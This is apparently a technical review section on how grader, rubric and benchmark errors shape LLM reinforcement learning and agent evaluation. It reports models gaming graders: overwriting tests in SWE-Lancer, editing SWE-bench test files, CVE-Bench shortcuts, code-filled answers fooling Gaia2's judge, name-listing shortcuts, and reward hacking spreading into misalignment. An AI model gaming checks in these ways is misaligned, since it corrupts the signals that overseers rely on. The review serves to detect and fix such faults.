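Training made the errors more frequent. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that all three panel members rejected. In the medical run, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving.

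*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of criteria that the training judge credits but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. It treats the stronger judge's verdicts as an estimate of quality and looks for a gap that widens during training, because a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

The mistakes were of three kinds. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. A tester can write near-misses of each kind. For example, if a criterion asks for a drug's name and its main side effect, one probe should give only the name.

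The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but the panel is limited as a standard because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

### When the criterion is wrong

Every judge in the panel used the same rubric, so the panel could not detect a fault in it. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also asked strong judges to compare responses without a rubric. Strong judges preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model when they did not, on 78.4% of prompts according to Gupta and Joshi.

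The trained model had improved mainly on criteria that reward including something, while its responses became less accurate, less relevant and less concise, qualities that the rubrics barely covered. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the untrained model when they did not, which suggests that the rubric caused the disagreement. The verdict without the rubric does not prove that the untrained model was better, because judges without a rubric have preferences of their own.

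*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics more directly, with questions that the supplied documents cannot answer. One question requires a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials of prevention and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. An honest answer has to explain that no percentage follows from this evidence. But one criterion in a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials exist. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

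The judge followed the rubric correctly when it rewarded that answer. One wrong criterion made the reward both too lenient and too strict, because it gave points for an invented probability and deducted points from the honest response.

Qin and colleagues had a model write a rubric for each of 150 such questions, and then Claude Opus 5 write an answer designed to score highly on it. They counted the rubric as exploited if the answer scored at least as high as an honest one and broke a list of rules about what the documents support. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% to 26% across the eleven models that wrote them. On 45 questions chosen because several models had already failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%.

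The exact rates depend on which model decides whether each answer broke the rules. When the researchers changed only that model, the rate for one set of 45 rubrics went from 33% to 76%. Having the same model write new rubrics could also change the result. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics per question, and for 27 of the 45 questions, some rubrics failed and others held.

The evidence that the criteria matter is stronger. When the researchers turned the rules into rubrics, the attacker exploited none of the 45, though this test favours those rubrics because the same rules decided what counted as an exploit. Changing the judge on 60 attacks altered none of the verdicts, but only 10 of the 60 answers had broken the rules. A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the exploit rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5's rubrics, a change that could be chance, and from 67% to 49%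 for Sonnet 5's.

A rubric could also pass this test by rewarding every refusal to answer. To check for that, Qin and colleagues wrote 48 questions that the documents do answer. Rubrics from three Claude models ranked the correct answer above both a needless refusal and a confident mistake every time. Passing this check rules out only gross faults, because a crude rubric that rewarded decisiveness also passed, even though the attacker had exploited it on 64% of the hard questions.

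The attacker knew the rubric and tried to exploit it. In a small test without an attacker, a model wrote five answers to each of 18 questions, and the rubric was used to pick the best one. On the 13 questions with at least one honest answer, the picked answer was never dishonest. Training optimizes against the rubric harder than picking the best of five answers does, so a rubric that passes this test may still fail in training.

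### Choosing a probe for each fault

The same high score can come from either fault, so a builder has to vary the judge and the rubric separately:

| Probe | If the judge misapplies a criterion | If the criterion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judges apply the same rubric | They reject the credit | They give the same credit |
| Near-miss with a known verdict on each criterion | The judge's verdict differs from the known one | The verdicts agree |
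| Strong judges compare responses with and without the rubric | Little difference | Their preferences differ |
| Bad response written to score well | The score drops with a stronger judge | The score stays high with every judge |
| Known good response | It loses points only with the faulty judge | It loses points with every judge |

Scoring a known good response takes the least effort of these tests. In the ivermectin example, a score of 36 for an honest answer would have shown that the rubric was faulty, without any attack. Yu and colleagues do a similar check while writing rubrics: when they have a trusted reference answer, the model that writes the rubric must confirm that the answer meets every essential criterion. As with code, this check misses a criterion that the reference happens to meet but another good answer does not.

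Sound criteria, correctly applied, can still combine into a bad reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes one training collapse to giving each criterion a fixed number of points, which let the model collect easy points instead of meeting the criterion that mattered. The paper's fix is to group criteria that only make sense together and reward the group as a whole. Yu and colleagues give no reward if a response clearly fails an essential criterion, however many minor ones it meets.

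Probes that test one criterion at a time cannot detect this fault, because each verdict is correct. In the headache example, a response that names the cause and the dose but never explains when to see a doctor earns half the reward. That may be too much, depending on what the rubric's author wanted. By scoring a few such responses before training, the author can see how much reward the weights give them.

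## Graders of whole agent runs: τ-bench and Gaia2

The grader of an agent that books flights or manages a calendar has to check whether a whole series of actions did what the user wanted, whereas a judge can grade an essay from its text alone.

An agent may be able to take the same actions in several equally good orders. For example, it can message two colleagues in either order, but it has to wait for their replies before acting on them. An agent can also complete the task but do damage along the way, such as cancelling someone else's booking. Sometimes the agent should change nothing, for example when a customer wants a refund that the rules forbid.

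### Comparing the final state

τ-bench tests customer service agents for an airline and an online shop. The agent gets a set of company rules, a customer to talk to, and tools that read and change a database. Afterwards, the grader compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. On some tasks, it also checks that the agent's replies contain a particular piece of text.

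This comparison ignores the order of the actions, so any route to the right final state passes. It covers the whole database, so an unwanted change to another booking makes the run fail. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten benchmarks and found that WebArena (websites) and OSWorld (desktop software) check only the parts of the state relevant to the task. An agent could complete an OSWorld task, do something harmful elsewhere on the computer and still pass.

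### An agent that does nothing

Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the ticket, apply the rules and refuse. The database should then be unchanged at the end, as it would be if the agent did nothing.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns an empty response and another that outputs all the data it can find:

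| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. The second agent passed a few more tasks because the text those tasks required was copied word for word from the database.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as an overestimate of 38%, but it is that large only for an agent that does nothing. A working agent's score may be inflated much less, because an agent that refuses for the right reason deserves to pass. However, the grader cannot distinguish a correct refusal from doing nothing, so as a training reward it would score both equally.

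τ-bench met the checklist's requirements for hand-checked answers and a reference solution, neither of which reveals this problem. Running a trivial agent does, but of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA had published a result for anything like one. On an impossible task, the builder also has to decide what a correct refusal must include, such as looking up the ticket or explaining the decision, because the final database cannot show it.

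τ-bench has since been through outside audits and repairs, according to Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*. Some researchers leave out the awkward tasks instead. For a study of how agents recover from errors, *ReIn* (2026) dropped tasks whose reference actions leave the database unchanged, as well as those that require a transfer to a human. It kept 27 of 50 airline tasks and 71 of 115 retail tasks. An agent that does nothing should fail the remaining tasks, but they no longer test whether an agent can refuse.

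Zhang and colleagues test the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, with more demanding probes: an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. The shortened run is a useful near-miss because it lacks only that last change.

They also had language models write new graders for these tasks. One accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database recorded no identity check. Another rejected a correct booking with one free bag, but a grader written with access to a library of airline rules accepted it. Zhang and colleagues instruct the models to trust the database over the conversation wherever both are relevant, because an agent can say it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't.

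### What the checklist found elsewhere

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It requires that only an agent with the intended ability can complete a task, and that a pass means the task is complete. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with the first requirement, and seven had problems with the second. The researchers also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web software.

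| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% without solving a task |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a command in a log without confirming that it ran | About 33 points too high |
| KernelBench | Random inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable model judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
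| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

In one WebArena task, the correct travel time is 63 minutes. An agent gave two times that add up to 53 minutes, and the judge accepted the answer.

The OSWorld figure is probably an upper limit. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), so the agent would have had to solve every broken task to gain 28 points. The fault is clear, though, and a reference run recorded at release would not have revealed it, so a grader that depends on live websites needs retesting for as long as people use it.

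When Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, they fixed a second fault that they had noticed because agents kept passing one type of attack in trial runs. The agents were supposed to reach a server through the attacked website, but they could also reach it directly. Removing this shortcut lowered their success rate by 10%.

### How Gaia2 matches a run to a reference run

Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, compares actions instead of final states. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Time passes while the agent works, and messages can arrive at any point. The grader is also meant to serve as a training reward.

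For each scenario, a person writes a reference run containing the fewest actions that complete the task. It includes only write actions, which change something or send a message. The agent can read as many emails or calendar entries as it likes. The grader then works as follows:

1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. The counts must equal those in the reference run.
2. It goes through the reference actions in an order that respects their dependencies and looks for an action by the agent that uses the same tool.
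3. It compares the details of the two actions. Values such as the ID of the email being answered must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent.
4. It checks that the agent's action came after the actions it depends on.
5. If the reference action has a set delay, the agent's action may be at most 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

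The run fails if any reference action has no match. Suppose a user asks the agent to message several colleagues about who is ordering a taxi, and to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The agent can send the messages in any order and in its own words, but if nobody replies, it must order the taxi between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after sending them.

An agent that does nothing fails, because every reference run includes a message to the user. When a request is impossible, the agent has to say so.

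Matching actions also catches damage that the agent later undoes. If an agent creates a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it, the final state is right, but the grader rejects the run for its extra write actions. Froger and colleagues consider this an advantage, for instance when safety matters. Many users would not care about a corrected calendar entry, so whether the rejection is an error depends on what the designer wanted.

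The method assumes that only one set of write actions is correct. If the reference run uses the Chats app and the agent sends the same message through the Messages app, the grader rejects the agent's run. Froger and colleagues try to prevent such cases by writing precise instructions. With vaguer instructions, the same grader would reject more valid runs.

### Altered runs and human labels

Froger and colleagues tested the grader on altered reference runs, using changes known either to keep a run valid or to make it invalid. They checked that the grader accepted the valid runs and rejected the invalid ones. Under the rules above, for example, it should accept a run that swaps two independent messages, but reject one that orders the taxi before sending the messages. The researchers could repeat these tests quickly whenever they changed the grader.

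They note that these tests catch only behaviour they had anticipated, and that an altered reference run may not resemble anything a real agent does. They therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand. As a baseline, they gave a single model judge all the agent's actions and all the criteria at once. Both graders used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| | Gaia2's grader | Single model judge |
|---|---|---|
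| Agreement with the human labels | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Precision: share of accepted runs that were correct | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Recall: share of correct runs that were accepted | 0.95 | 0.83 |

These figures imply that about a third of the 450 runs were correct. On that basis, Gaia2's grader accepted roughly 0.5% of wrong runs and rejected 5% of correct ones, compared with about 33% and 17% for the single judge. If only 10% of runs were correct and these rates stayed the same, about 5% of the runs rewarded by Gaia2's grader would be wrong, compared with nearly 80% for the single judge. The 0.5% is imprecise because it is based on only one or two wrongly accepted runs.

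The labels record the verdict that the grader was expected to give, so rejecting a run that used the wrong messaging app may count as correct even if a user would have been satisfied with the run. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, recall fell to 0.89, which about doubled the false rejections. The researchers had adjusted the judge's prompts for Llama.

### A false acceptance that appeared in training

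When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the grader as a training reward, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where it looks up information and sends the user a single answer. The agent began filling that answer with increasingly complicated strings of code. The judge accepted one message that consisted mostly of nested conditions and contained no useful information.

Search tasks were the weak point because their reference run has only one write action. The agent can pass the checks on tools and order by sending one message, so the verdict depends on the model judge. Altering a reference run in expected ways would not produce a message that exploits this, and an agent that had never trained against the grader would have little reason to write one.

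The researchers added a check, identical for every task, on the style of the agent's text. In later training runs, it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking, but those runs don't rule out other text that could fool both checks. A builder can at least add the code-filled message to the set of altered runs, so that any later version of the grader that accepts it fails the test.

### Flaws in ten agent benchmarks

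BenchJack, the automated attacker that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, also recorded every weakness it noticed. Wang and colleagues report 219 flaws, which they sort into eight classes. The last column shows how many benchmarks had a flaw of that class behind the main exploit, and some benchmarks count twice:

| Class | What is wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
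| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs material that the agent controls | 2 |
| Weak string matching | Keywords are enough to pass | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader rewards something easier than the task | 1 |
| Prompt injection | The agent's text can manipulate a model judge | 0 |
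| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it does not need | 0 |

The total of 219 flaws is a poor guide to how vulnerable the benchmarks are, because some flaws cannot be exploited by themselves and many affect only one task. Isolation failures were less common than some other classes, but a single one could expose every task in a benchmark. The near-perfect scores are stronger evidence than the count because Wang and colleagues confirmed the main exploits by running them.

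BenchJack does not check for graders that reject correct runs, but OSWorld has that problem too. Honest agents failed some of its browser tasks because websites had changed.

### Loopholes that models used without being told to

BenchJack was built to cheat, whereas the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, looked for cheating by models in ordinary evaluations. It used language models to search its past evaluation records, and people confirmed each successful case. CAISI divides the cases into solution contamination, where the model finds the answer somewhere it was not meant to look, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

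| Benchmark | Class | Runs solved by cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

CVE-Bench had the highest rate because its grader checks a server for an effect, such as a crash, and models found ways to cause the effect without using the weakness the task was about. As with the empty runs in τ-bench, the final state was right but did not show whether the agent had done the task. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, and the benchmark's developers have since released a version that closes some of these loopholes.

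The rates are low partly because many attempts failed. For instance, some models edited the test files in SWE-bench Verified, but the grader restores those files before running them. CAISI's search may also have missed cases, and the records come from models released in 2025 or earlier. In later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five frontier models tried to get around the rules of hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

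CAISI counts a run as cheating even if the instructions never ruled out the shortcut. According to NIST's *Background*, whether a run is cheating depends on what the evaluator intended, not on whether the model understood that its behavior was unwanted. By that standard, a grader that rewards such a run has made a false acceptance.

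## How grader errors change what a model learns in training

Two graders with the same error rates can have different effects on training. If a grader's errors are random, the model mostly learns more slowly. But if the grader wrongly accepts something the model can learn to produce, the model may stop improving or even lose abilities it already had.

### The Youden index and the learning signal

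The simplest case is a grader whose errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct. As before, *a* is the false acceptance rate and *r* is the false rejection rate. A wrong attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability *a*, so its expected reward is *a*. A correct attempt's expected reward is 1 − *r*. If *c* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

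expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*c* = *a* + *Jc*

If a grader accepts 5% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones, wrong attempts earn 0.05 on average and correct ones earn 0.90. The difference, 0.85, is the Youden index, *J*.

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which is *a* + *Jp* if a share *p* of the attempts is correct. This removes *a* and leaves *J*(1 − *p*) for a correct attempt and −*Jp* for a wrong one. When 10% of attempts are correct, these are 0.765 and −0.085, compared with 0.9 and −0.1 under a perfect grader. The grader's errors make the learning signal 15% weaker but do not change its direction.

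If *J* is 0, the grader accepts correct and wrong attempts at the same rate, so its rewards carry no information about correctness. This is true both of a grader that decides by coin toss and of one that accepts 90% of attempts regardless of quality. If *J* is below 0, wrong attempts receive higher rewards on average than correct ones, and training makes wrong attempts more common.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a large group, this is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* = *a* + *Jp* is the share of attempts that earn a reward. The strength of the signal then depends on how often the model succeeds, as well as on *J*. The table shows the signal as a percentage of what a perfect grader would give, for two graders that both have a *J* of 0.85:

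| Share of attempts that are correct | 5% false acceptance, 10% false rejection | 10% false acceptance, 5% false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 66% |
| 50% | 85% | 85% |
| 90% | 66% | 75% |

False acceptance weakens the training signal more on tasks the model usually fails, and false rejection weakens it more on tasks the model usually solves.

### Training with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, derived the role of *J* under GRPO and tested it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped some of the verdicts at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt. The results after training are averages of five runs:

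| *J* | False acceptance | False rejection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As predicted, the model improved when *J* was clearly positive, barely changed at 0 and got worse below 0. Rad and colleagues suggest that the collapse at −0.1 was so severe partly because a deteriorating model may write responses that exceed the length limit. These get no reward even if they are correct, which adds false rejections and lowers *J* further.

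The theory also predicts that random errors slow training but don't lower the model's eventual accuracy, as long as *J* is positive. If *J* is 0.5, the model should take about twice as long to reach the same accuracy as with a perfect grader. The experiment could not confirm this because it ended after 1,410 steps, when the models trained with noisy grading were still less accurate.

The prediction also depends on the training method. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. According to Rad and colleagues' own analysis, training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower *J* means lower final accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that reward errors lead to a strictly worse model. In their experiments, random errors reduced performance by between 0.2 and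 30.7 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi think these reductions do not necessarily conflict with Rad and colleagues' work, because the experiments used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training.

In the ICML workshop paper *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more computation could make up for a bad grader. They trained two small Qwen models on grade-school arithmetic with grader error rates of up to 50%, using 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem. More attempts helped at every error level but did not close the gap with a perfect grader. Their training included a KL penalty, so Rad and colleagues' analysis would also predict a lasting gap.

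A run with grader errors could still beat an error-free run that used much less computation. In a further test, the larger model did better with 64 attempts per problem and 30% errors than with four attempts and no errors. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each setting only once, so individual results are uncertain.

Even for random errors, *J* does not determine the result. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compared several ways of inverting 10% of the verdicts, all of which give a *J* of 0.8. When the errors inverted every verdict in a group, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a best score of 0.891, close to the 0.900 it reached without errors. When they inverted verdicts on individual attempts, its best score was 0.864, though in only two runs. A wrong verdict on one attempt also changes the average and standard deviation that GRPO uses for the rest of the group. Gupta and Joshi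 also cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of verdicts were inverted, although *J* was 0.4.

A model's score can also rise when *J* is 0. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen mathematics model that gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Most of the gain disappeared on a newer benchmark, possibly because the model's earlier training data included MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A higher benchmark score therefore does not prove that the grader was informative.

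### Errors that follow a pattern

Real graders usually make the same mistake whenever an attempt has a particular feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors systematic. The rate of these errors can change during training, because the model can learn to produce the feature or avoid it.

To study the effect, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on sums of decimal numbers. They started with a perfect grader and added one kind of error at a time. They then tested each trained model on 500 new questions, with 16 attempts at each:

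| Grader used in training | Qwen: correct answers | OLMo: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects responses with a common LaTeX formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects responses without that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
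| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false rejections did little lasting harm in three of the four cases, because the models learned to avoid the format that the grader rejected. But OLMo lost almost nine points when the grader required the marker, about as much as it lost with some of the random errors.

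In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic. A model may therefore adapt to a strict grader by changing how it writes, which matters if people are meant to read the answers. It can't adapt if the grader rejects every answer to a class of questions, because nothing it tries there will earn a reward.

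Systematic false acceptances were much more damaging. When the grader accepted answers within a margin of the right one, the models quickly learned to give answers within that margin. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer they gave. Almost every attempt in a group then earned the same reward, which left GRPO with little training signal, and accuracy stopped rising.

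The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. Models trained with "Certainly" opened with that word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. Those trained with "python" earned full reward for writing something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output, instead of doing the calculation.

### Which triggers lead to collapse

Egashira and colleagues wanted to know whether they could predict these outcomes from the untrained model. For a given phrase, they averaged the advantages a perfect grader would have given the responses containing it, and they call this average the conditional advantage. It is positive if responses with the phrase are better than average and negative if they are worse.

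They then ran about 60 training runs on OLMo, each with a grader that accepted any response containing one particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of untrained responses containing it | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
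| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A common phrase associated with bad answers, "reason step by", led to collapse, with the model repeating its instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase with a similar conditional advantage did no harm, because the model learned to solve the problems before it learned to use the phrase. Phrases associated with good answers became more common along with those answers and caused the model's performance to plateau.

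The model also has to produce the trigger sometimes. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty grader had no effect on it. The outcome also depended on how often the trigger worked. When "python" earned a false acceptance only 80% of the time, training was badly delayed but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit it.

The false acceptance rate before training poorly predicted these effects. In one experiment, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the grader accepted by limiting it to those on one side of the right answer. The new grader made fewer errors at the start of training but produced worse models, probably because it led them to guess consistently too high or too low.

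Using a perfect grader on some of the steps helped. With one on a tenth of the steps, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse with "python" required it on half of them. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### A logic checker that accepted lists

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, while *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a weakness that comes from how a checker decides what counts as correct. In its tasks, a model sees descriptions of several trains, some going east and some west, and has to write a logical rule that explains the difference. A good rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker applies the rule to the same trains and checks whether it gives the right directions.

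A model can pass by listing each train's direction, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars but keep their colours and other properties. They then apply the model's original rule to the renamed trains, without asking for a new answer. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails.

They gave 1,000 tasks to each of a range of models and counted the answers that passed the original check but failed after the renaming:

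| Model | Answers that passed only the original check |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3 7B | 0 |
| Eight models trained without RLVR | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. The results are less clear-cut, since two OLMo models with that training took none, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Comparing the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and only it took shortcuts.

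A controlled experiment gives the best evidence that the checker was responsible. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renamed version. In the copy trained with the original checker, the original reward and the reward under renaming diverged at about step 250. The original reward kept rising while the reward under renaming levelled off, and by the end they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the copy trained with the renamed version, the two rewards did not diverge.

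Renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A rule that described each eastbound train separately by its colours and shapes would still pass, even though it would be little better than a list. Some models had also begun to write lists that looked like general rules. The conditions in one GPT-5 answer named individual cars, but a person skimming it could mistake it for a real solution.

### The pattern across 58 studies

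Gupta and Joshi's survey supports the distinction between random and exploitable errors. In their summary, an error's structure determines what kind of harm it does, and its rate determines how much. Random errors mostly delay learning. False acceptances that the model can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, as happened when the model judges rewarded single symbols and empty phrases. Systematic errors that the model cannot exploit tend to have limited effects, as with MBPP's lenient tests, or to lower accuracy gradually.

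The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics tasks. Gupta and Joshi found audits of graders for agents but no studies of how those graders' errors affect training.

### Correcting for known error rates

Random errors that weaken the signal by a known amount should be correctable. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. One of them, the backward correction, needs both error rates. In its basic form, it subtracts the false acceptance rate, *a*, from each reward and divides the result by *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones, an accepted attempt counts as 1.118 and a rejected one as −0.059. The corrected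 rewards average exactly 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones.

Dividing by *J* also magnifies chance variation, so the backward correction becomes unreliable as *J* approaches 0. The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, which a small language model can estimate during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 with a grader that rejected certain formats. With real graders, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. They also point out that GRPO's normalisation would cancel either correction, so trainers have to apply the correction after normalising.

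Both methods assume the same error rates for every question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested the forward correction where that assumption fails. They replaced answers in the key with a Qwen model's wrong answers. When half of the key was wrong, the correction did no better than ordinary GRPO, and the model scored more than three points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on a correct key. Gupta and Joshi report that supplying the true error rates did not help.

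If the key is wrong, the grader rejects every correct answer to that question, so *r* is 1 and the formula for *J* gives −*a*. The training signal for that question is therefore zero if *a* is zero and favors wrong answers otherwise, even if the average *J* across all questions is positive. GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so correct keys for other questions don't fix the problem. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't fix it either.

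Correcting the answers was the only remedy that worked. Zhu and Kang did this by hand for 600 database queries and found that 62% had errors. Across five models, training on the original answers gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. They also found that earlier research had underestimated the harm from wrong answer keys. About 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one widely discussed dataset were right.

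### Which error to reduce first

Researchers disagree about whether builders should minimise false acceptance first or aim for the highest *J*. Gupta and Joshi cite *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* for the first position and Rad and colleagues for the second, but neither paper fully supports the position it is cited for. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* acknowledges that its experiment with unequal error rates cannot settle the question. Rad and colleagues also warn that false acceptances are especially dangerous, because at a *J* of 0.3 their model did worse with 70% false acceptance than with 70% false rejection.

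Rad and colleagues say their theory supports that result, but the part they cite supports the opposite conclusion. It predicts that once most attempts are correct, the remaining mistakes disappear faster if the grader makes no false rejections. This prediction is compatible with the experimental result, because the model in the experiment never solved more than about a fifth of the problems. At that success rate, the formula for GRPO's signal also implies that false acceptance does more harm.

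Mitsuhashi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion and recommend reducing false rejection, but their data do not support this well. Their fitted formula for the larger model predicts that a 30% rate of either error alone would raise accuracy by about eight points, which suggests a poor fit. The formula for the smaller model predicts a loss of about six points from 30% false acceptance and two points from 30% false rejection.

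When grader errors are random, whether reducing false acceptance or false rejection helps more depends on how often the model succeeds. A builder who knows that rate can calculate which change would strengthen the training signal more. In practice, the two positions often lead to the same fix. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured graders whose rejections are more reliable than their acceptances. Public code tests accepted 9% to 18% of wrong programs, and a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems accepted 87% to 91% of the wrong ones. The language model rejected few correct answers, so reducing false acceptance would be the main way to raise its *J* as well.

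Neither the false acceptance rate nor *J* reliably predicts the harm from errors the model can exploit. The "python" grader made few mistakes at the start of training but still ruined the model. Builders should therefore look first for false acceptances that the model can learn to produce, even if they are rare.

### When reward hacking spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) links reward hacking to misbehaviour beyond the task on which a model learned to hack. An exploitable grader is therefore a safety problem as well as a cause of lower accuracy.

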